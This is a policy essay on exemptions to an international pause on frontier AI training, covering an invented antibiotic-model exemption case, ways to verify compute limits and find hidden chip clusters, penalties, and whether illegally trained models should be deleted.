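Scholefield and colleagues describe three proposals that would let one international institution continue frontier development while everyone else stopped. In the first, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only developer allowed to train models above a computation limit, set at 10^24 FLOP in one version. In the second, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and it could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The third, for an international joint AI lab, bases its limits on estimated risk instead of computation.

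The Joint AI Safety Laboratory would build models and study how to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend. The main argument for it is that it would end the race among companies. A single developer could spend longer on testing without losing customers to a less careful rival, and the member governments could stop it if they objected to its work. It could also give scientists a reason to work for the international system instead of against it.

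Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty without this exemption. Governments' AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and audit every model above it. Member countries would have to halt any model whose risk the institutes found unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes this as a conditional pause. An international laboratory could still train large models under the treaty, but its models would have to pass the same audits as a company's.

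There is a good reason to refuse a shared international laboratory special permission to exceed the computing limit. The limit exists because nobody knows how to build much stronger systems safely, and putting several governments in charge does not make an unsafe run safe. If the laboratory is allowed a run above the limit, countries will ask why their own urgent projects cannot have the same permission. A shared laboratory might have better guards and less commercial pressure, but it would also put the world's most dangerous model in one building, with staff from countries that spy on each other.

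Supporters could reply that people will learn to control stronger systems only by building them carefully, and that a shared laboratory is the least bad place to do it. That argument supports creating one when the pause starts to end. Scher and colleagues treat a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions. Finke sees practical problems even then, because governments have rarely created anything so powerful, and if the treaty required a particular country to join before the limits rose, that country could prolong the pause by staying out.

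### Defense and national security

Existing AI law tends to exclude military work. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company builds them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defense and does not require members to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

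These exclusions do limited damage in laws that mainly protect consumers and citizens' rights. An AI company that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has to follow the AI Act for its civilian business. A pause with the same exclusion would fail, because the danger comes from training the model, not from selling it. A company could take a defense contract, train a frontier model under it and wait for the pause to end. The United States and China would each assume that the other was doing this, so neither would have much reason to keep its own companies within the limit.

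Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply their treaty to both military and civilian models. Scher and colleagues' draft has no military exemption from its training limits, but it makes inspections less intrusive at sensitive sites. For example, foreign inspectors might have less physical access to an intelligence agency's data center and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their commentary that countries might consider such differences unfair. Less intrusive inspections are still a better compromise than exempting military models, since they protect secrets without permitting the forbidden training.

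Governments may refuse to sign a treaty that seems to leave them defenseless. But under the treaty they could still use existing models and train narrow systems for tasks such as spotting missile launches. To train anything larger, a defense ministry could apply in secret to reviewers with security clearances from more than one member country. The national security exception in the 2014 virus pause at least required an official to decide on each project.

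A standing exemption is also a poor answer to the fear that a country outside the treaty will catch up. Finke would instead let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data center took to build. Withdrawal is public, so other members would know that the limits no longer held, whereas they might never learn of a secret military program.

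### An invented application

The following case is invented, including all its figures. A drug company asks to train a model on 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft treaty's limit, to find antibiotics for two species of bacteria that resist nearly every existing drug. The treaty explicitly permits research on drug discovery, but that does not exempt a training run from the limit. The planned model has 50 billion weights and would train on 10 trillion tokens:

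6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The need is real, because hospitals are losing patients to both species. The company's laboratory can test 1,000 compounds a year to see whether they kill the bacteria without harming human cells. About one in 20 of the compounds that pass this test later proves safe in animals, so 20 of every 1,000 must pass to produce one candidate for human trials each year. Reviewers accept this target but reject the company's broader claim to need "a leading model for chemistry."

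To see whether a smaller model would do, an independent team has several models each choose 1,000 compounds from a secret collection that other laboratories have already tested. The best existing model finds three successes. Pilot models trained on chemical and biological data alone find four with 10^22 FLOP and nine with 10^23. If a tenfold increase in computation keeps multiplying the successes by 2.25, the forecast is:

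- At 10^24 FLOP: 9 × 2.25 ≈ 20
- At 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP: about 23

The limit might therefore be just enough, but a forecast based on so few successes could easily be wrong. The reviewers also ask whether the company could use the larger pilot model and test twice as many compounds. That would nearly meet the target, but it would require a second laboratory, which would take four years to build.

The training run uses more computation than necessary. Half of the 10 trillion tokens are ordinary text and computer code, which the company included so that chemists could question the model in plain English. The chemists can work without that ability, and removing the text and code would halve the run to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also make the model narrow. But the model still would not qualify for a low-hazard exemption, because a model that predicts which molecules harm human cells could help someone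 look for poisons.

The reviewers recommend approval on the terms below. The regulator accepts them and publishes its reasons.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Computation | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP including post-training, plus 10 percent for restarts after hardware failures |
| Compulsory stop | At 10^24 FLOP, testers repeat the compound test and check for dangerous abilities; training continues only if the model has missed the target and is safe enough to go on |
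| Data and methods | No general text or code, no outputs from general-purpose models, and no unapproved training techniques |
| Security | Tier 3 conditions; the weights stay in a monitored data center that the company does not control |
| Use | Named staff may search for drugs against the two species; software screens every proposed compound for likely poisons |
| Work on a substitute | The company starts building the second laboratory within six months |
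| Expiry | Permission to train ends after six months; permission to use the model ends after two years, with one possible renewal |

The company might never use the exemption, because the run ends at the compulsory stop if the model reaches 20 successes at 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise, training resumes from the same point and little work is lost. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100 chips could do all the permitted computation in about 19 days, so six months leaves plenty of time for the tests.

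The company might reasonably complain that limiting the model to two species wastes much of its value. It could apply to add a third, but reviewers would again ask about need and alternatives. Without this review, an exemption for two infections could gradually expand to cover the whole drug industry.

### How an exemption ends, and how a pause ends

When an exemption for CFCs expired, factories stopped making them and companies eventually used up their stocks. But a model still exists after the permission to train it expires, so regulators need to set a separate end date for its use. They also need control of the weights from the start, because a company cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. In the hypothetical case, the data center would cut off the company's access.

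An exemption should end early if the developer has used up the permitted computation, if an ordinary model can do the same job, or if the developer breaks the conditions. A regulator should also be able to suspend it immediately if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. If an exemption ends only because its term has expired, training needs no grace period, but users could have a few months to switch to something else, just as patients were given time to switch from CFC inhalers.

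Renewal should require a new application with new evidence. Regulators should also cap the total computation for all exemptions each year. Otherwise a long series of individually reasonable approvals could restart frontier development without anyone having decided to end the pause. Something like this happened with the virus research. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told reporters in 2017 that lifting the pause was not a particularly significant change, because NIH had been approving some of the experiments all along. He called the new policy "just a way of regularizing the process," Scientific American reported.

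Ending the pause is a different kind of decision from granting an exemption. The drug company's exemption depends on facts about two infections and one model, and it leaves the limit unchanged for everyone else. Raising or removing the limit depends on whether people can build stronger AI safely. Finke distinguishes conditions for relaxing a treaty, for instance by raising its computing limit in steps, from conditions for terminating it. Either could be based on expert agreement that the risks have fallen, or on progress in explaining how models work.

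Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A fixed term is easy to verify, but Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend the time preparing to expand.

The two decisions therefore need opposite defaults. A project should stop when its exemption expires unless officials renew it, because stopping usually causes a delay at worst. When a pause reaches its review date, the limits should stay in force unless governments decide to lift them. Otherwise, a diplomatic deadlock would restart the race. Governments might accept this more readily if they could withdraw with notice, as Finke proposes.

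Some conditions on exempt projects would remain if the limit were raised. At a limit of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the drug company would no longer need permission for the size of its run, but it would still have to screen for poisons and protect the weights because those conditions depend on what the model can do.

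## Checking exempt AI work and answering violations

Once regulators approve a project like the antibiotic model, inspectors have to check that the company trains only that model. They need to find out how much computation the project used, whether the chips were training a model or only running one, what methods and data went into the training, and what the finished system can do.

The amount of computation is the easiest thing to check. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, the permitted run should take 1,000 H100 chips about 19 days. If the data center's records show 30 days of work, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company has to explain the difference.

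Telling training from inference is harder because the same chips do both. But chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model, while chips answering customers' questions hardly need to communicate outside a small group. Inspectors need to read the code and data to check the methods, and they need to test the finished system to find out what it can do.

Existing laws do little of this. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to confirm those figures.

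### Declarations and records

Declarations are ready to use now. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government before a large training run, and the cloud company confirms the notice before providing the chips. Declarations reveal honest misunderstandings and give inspectors claims to check, but they don't reveal what a developer leaves out.

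Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between them. Software can identify AI training from such records with 95 percent accuracy, according to research Ansari cites, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The records also don't cover companies that own their chips.

Sales records cover more of the market. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace all but about a million. But a sales record does not show where a chip is now. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

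Servers at known locations could help verify where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari considers a software version feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years.

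The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to this year's defense bill, would require exported AI chips to have some safeguard against smuggling, such as location checks. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even a working location check would not show what a chip is computing.

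### Inspectors on site

Governments could also send inspectors without waiting for new technology. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with a register, and install cameras and power meters. They could also be stationed on site permanently, as at US commercial nuclear plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors each. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

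Inspectors have to arrive with little or no warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's option for "periodic" audits would give owners time to move incriminating equipment. The draft treaty handles this better, because a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime.

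But such a demand would need the agreement of every member of the treaty's council, initially the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. Both would still gather their own intelligence, but a country under suspicion should not have a vote on whether inspectors may enter.

An inspector cannot tell what program is running by looking at a rack of chips, but measuring the electric current the chips draw may eventually help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including periods when the experimenter hid training inside supposed customer work. The method is still at the laboratory stage and far from ready to monitor a data center with thousands of chips.

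### Audits of code and data

An auditor who can read the code and data can look for forbidden methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking training runs for unfamiliar techniques and running AI-text detectors on the training data. The detectors could help enforce the antibiotic project's ban on outputs from general-purpose models. Both checks work only on monitored chips, but they may still catch some violators who have a small secret data center, because those violators would also want to use the much larger monitored clusters.

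The auditor also has to know that the code on the screen is the code that ran. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes one solution, which is to repeat a small part of the declared work on other chips and compare the results. Suppose a company divides its records into 10,000 segments and falsifies 2 percent of them. If inspectors rerun 100 segments at random, the chance that they catch at least one false one is:

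1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 percent

Catching such a small share matters in a large data center because two percent of 100,000 H100s is 2,000 chips, which could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

The calculation assumes that a rerun reliably exposes a false record and that the company cannot rewrite its records afterward. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data entering or leaving a cluster, which would provide evidence for such checks. Auditors can already read code, but Scher describes the technology for confirming what code ran as early-stage research. None of these methods detects undeclared chips.

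### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal work that leaves no record. Rumors and a journalist's questions, not inspections, exposed the pBR322 and Cline violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations.

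Their treaty would also void any contract term that stops employees from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They are less sure about paying informants, since governments might see the payments as bribing their citizens to betray them. The EU already protects people who report violations of its AI Act, but there is no international asylum scheme for AI whistleblowers.

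Interviews are least useful against a small, loyal team. They would also become less useful if AI systems took over the research, because there would be fewer people to ask.

### Chips that report their own use

The most complete record would come from the chips themselves. An H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Under one proposal, security circuits would give each chip an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip would stop until a regulator renewed it. Such a chip could automatically enforce an exempt project's computing limit, but it would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous.

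Nobody has built a working prototype of the hardware checks. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts expect hardware checks between rival countries to be in production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while others think they will never work. A pause that began in 2027 would have to rely on inspectors and records for its first several years.

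### Finding and gathering the chips

All these checks except interviews and sales records depend on knowing where the chips are. The draft treaty would therefore require every cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building, but would still own them and could use them remotely.

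Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and repair them in secret.

The treaty's text gives governments 120 days to find and register all these clusters, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest. Two years is more believable. The table combines the appendix's timetable with what Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites could detect.

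| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline in the appendix | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |

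One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every one that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore go undetected, and it could exceed the training limit in less than two weeks. Power records would not help much, since many ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a cluster that size.

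Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls. They think a determined owner might hide 10,000 chips or more. Yet the eight proposals they compare focus more on monitoring chips whose location is already known. Regulators would have to find small clusters mainly through sales records, informants and searches, because they have nothing like the air measurements that exposed illegal CFC-11.

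### Why governments may run out of time

Barnett argued in August 2026 that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they decide to use it. One reason is that chips are spreading, through smuggling and through legal sales to more countries and smaller buyers. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile them. Better algorithms and methods of training across many sites also mean that inspectors have to find smaller clusters.

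Another reason is that a company may train a model that is dangerous just to run, which would force governments to monitor inference too. The politics could also get harder as people come to depend on AI, companies gain influence, and rival countries refuse to admit inspectors.

Barnett thinks governments could reverse some of these changes, such as the growing influence of AI companies. Recovering scattered chips would be difficult, and withdrawing a published algorithm or a released model would be almost impossible. Nobody knows how to recognize the point of no return in advance, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could start recording where chips are, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and encourage small buyers to rent chips instead.

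The argument is strongest for algorithms and released models, and weaker for hardware because AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. If governments tracked all new chips, the hidden stock would gradually matter less. That is a good reason to start tracking chips at the factories, and doing so would cost little even if no pause followed.

### Work moved abroad or kept small

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer could avoid checks on chip locations by renting a data center in another country. A national pause should therefore apply to a company's work wherever it happens, including work by subsidiaries and contractors. An exemption should cover only a named project at named sites, and it should end if the model's weights are moved to an outside firm that hasn't accepted the same inspections.

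A national law would still not reach a foreign company with no business in the country. Under the draft treaty, members would put pressure on countries outside it by generally refusing to sell them AI chips. Each member would also be responsible for any part of prohibited research that happened on its territory. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop the work.

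Other developers might stay just below the reporting size. The treaty forbids this evasion, but governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of loose chips. Cloud companies could add up each customer's use and alert officials as it approached a limit. This would work only if the companies shared their totals, since a customer could otherwise rent a little from each.

### A scale of responses

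If every breach led to the same penalty, companies would have little reason to report their own mistakes. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish controls that prevent violations, such as chip licenses, from responses to them, such as fines and seizures. The table shows one possible way to make the responses more severe as a company's conduct becomes more serious.

| Conduct | Response to the company | What happens to the project |
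|---|---|---|
| Late form | Reminder, then a daily fine; more inspections if it happens again | Continues if the meters show that it is within its limits |
| Honest mistake, promptly reported | No fine, but a corrected method of counting | Stops until inspectors approve a restart |
| Concealed breach | Fine larger than the gain, loss of all exemptions, prosecution of those who lied | Ends; the regulator takes control of the weights |
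| Open refusal to admit inspectors | The same penalties, plus a court order to enter and seize chips | Officials cut the power at once |

Current AI laws would provide only part of this scale. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if the developer supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

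For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, which is large enough for the company to take seriously. California's maximum is about the cost of a single training run of 10^24 FLOP, so a rich company might treat it as a business expense. A pause would need much stronger penalties for secret training runs. The prison terms of up to 20 years in the bill by Sanders and Casar might deter executives, but they would be absurdly harsh for filing a form late.

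The treaty has a separate set of escalating steps for governments. A country accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb the data centers involved.

A threat to bomb the United States or China would be hard to believe, and carrying it out could start a war. Supporters of such threats reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse. Even if they are right, force would have no place in a dispute over an exempt medical project, because that dispute should end when officials switch off the chips.

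### Should an illegally trained model be deleted?

If a company is allowed to keep a model it trained illegally, a fine is in effect a license fee. US regulators have already required deletion in privacy cases. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete the facial recognition models it had developed using its customers' pictures.

Deletion is less reliable for a dangerous model. Barnett explains that training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in checkpoints, the versions saved during training. The developer can also extract a secret copy more easily than any outsider. A false claim of deletion is a realistic worry, since a judge found that the UCSF scientists had kept DNA from the pBR322 clones they said they had destroyed.

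Immediate deletion would also destroy evidence. After a concealed breach, officials should first seize the weights, find out what the model can do, and search for copies and for smaller models distilled from it. They should then delete everything they find and keep monitoring the developer's chips, in case a copy survives.

An honest mistake needs a milder remedy. If a training run went slightly over its budget, the company could return to the last checkpoint within the limit and delete the later ones. It would lose only the benefit of the extra training.

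Useful results from an illegal model are harder to deal with. If the antibiotic company secretly exceeded its limit and discovered a good drug, destroying the drug would punish patients. The company could instead surrender the patent and any profits, and other firms could make the drug. Nobody can confiscate what its engineers learned about training larger models, so the penalty has to be more than the profits.

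### Trade secrets, surveillance and small developers

AI companies have good reason to fear inspections, because their code and data are among their most valuable assets. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would read sensitive material at the training site, where a log would record what they opened, and they could not take storage devices away. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests data centers that rival countries would build and guard together, and chips that can run an agreed test without revealing the model to the tester. It cautions that such chips may not withstand every government's spies.

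These measures reduce the risk, but inspectors will still remember what they read. Under a national pause, exempt projects would need only domestic inspectors, but under a treaty, American companies would have to let Chinese officials examine their methods. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

They also concede that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They mainly reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near. Their other suggestions, including narrow legal powers, public reporting and oversight by several countries, are useful whether or not it is near.

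Some kinds of monitoring are also much more intrusive than others. A register of large clusters reveals little about private life. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses using software to scan everything people type into AI models, and the models' answers, for signs of forbidden research. The software would also scan conversations about illness, marriage and politics. A pause could limit this scanning to the models that research staff at frontier companies use, where forbidden research is most likely.

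Small developers worry more about paperwork than about espionage. The draft treaty would spare most of them the paperwork, because few own more than 16 H100s. A start-up that rents its chips might have nothing to file if the cloud company reported the totals. But Barnett's advice to favor renting over owning would make small developers more dependent on large cloud companies, some of which sell competing models.

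The burden would be heaviest just above the exemption threshold. A university with 24 H100s would have to register them and might have to send them to a monitored building. Scher and colleagues consider this reasonable because many researchers already work on remote computers. They also suggest that governments offer compensation or cheap electricity to owners who cooperate, but the university would have to pay for the move unless the government did.
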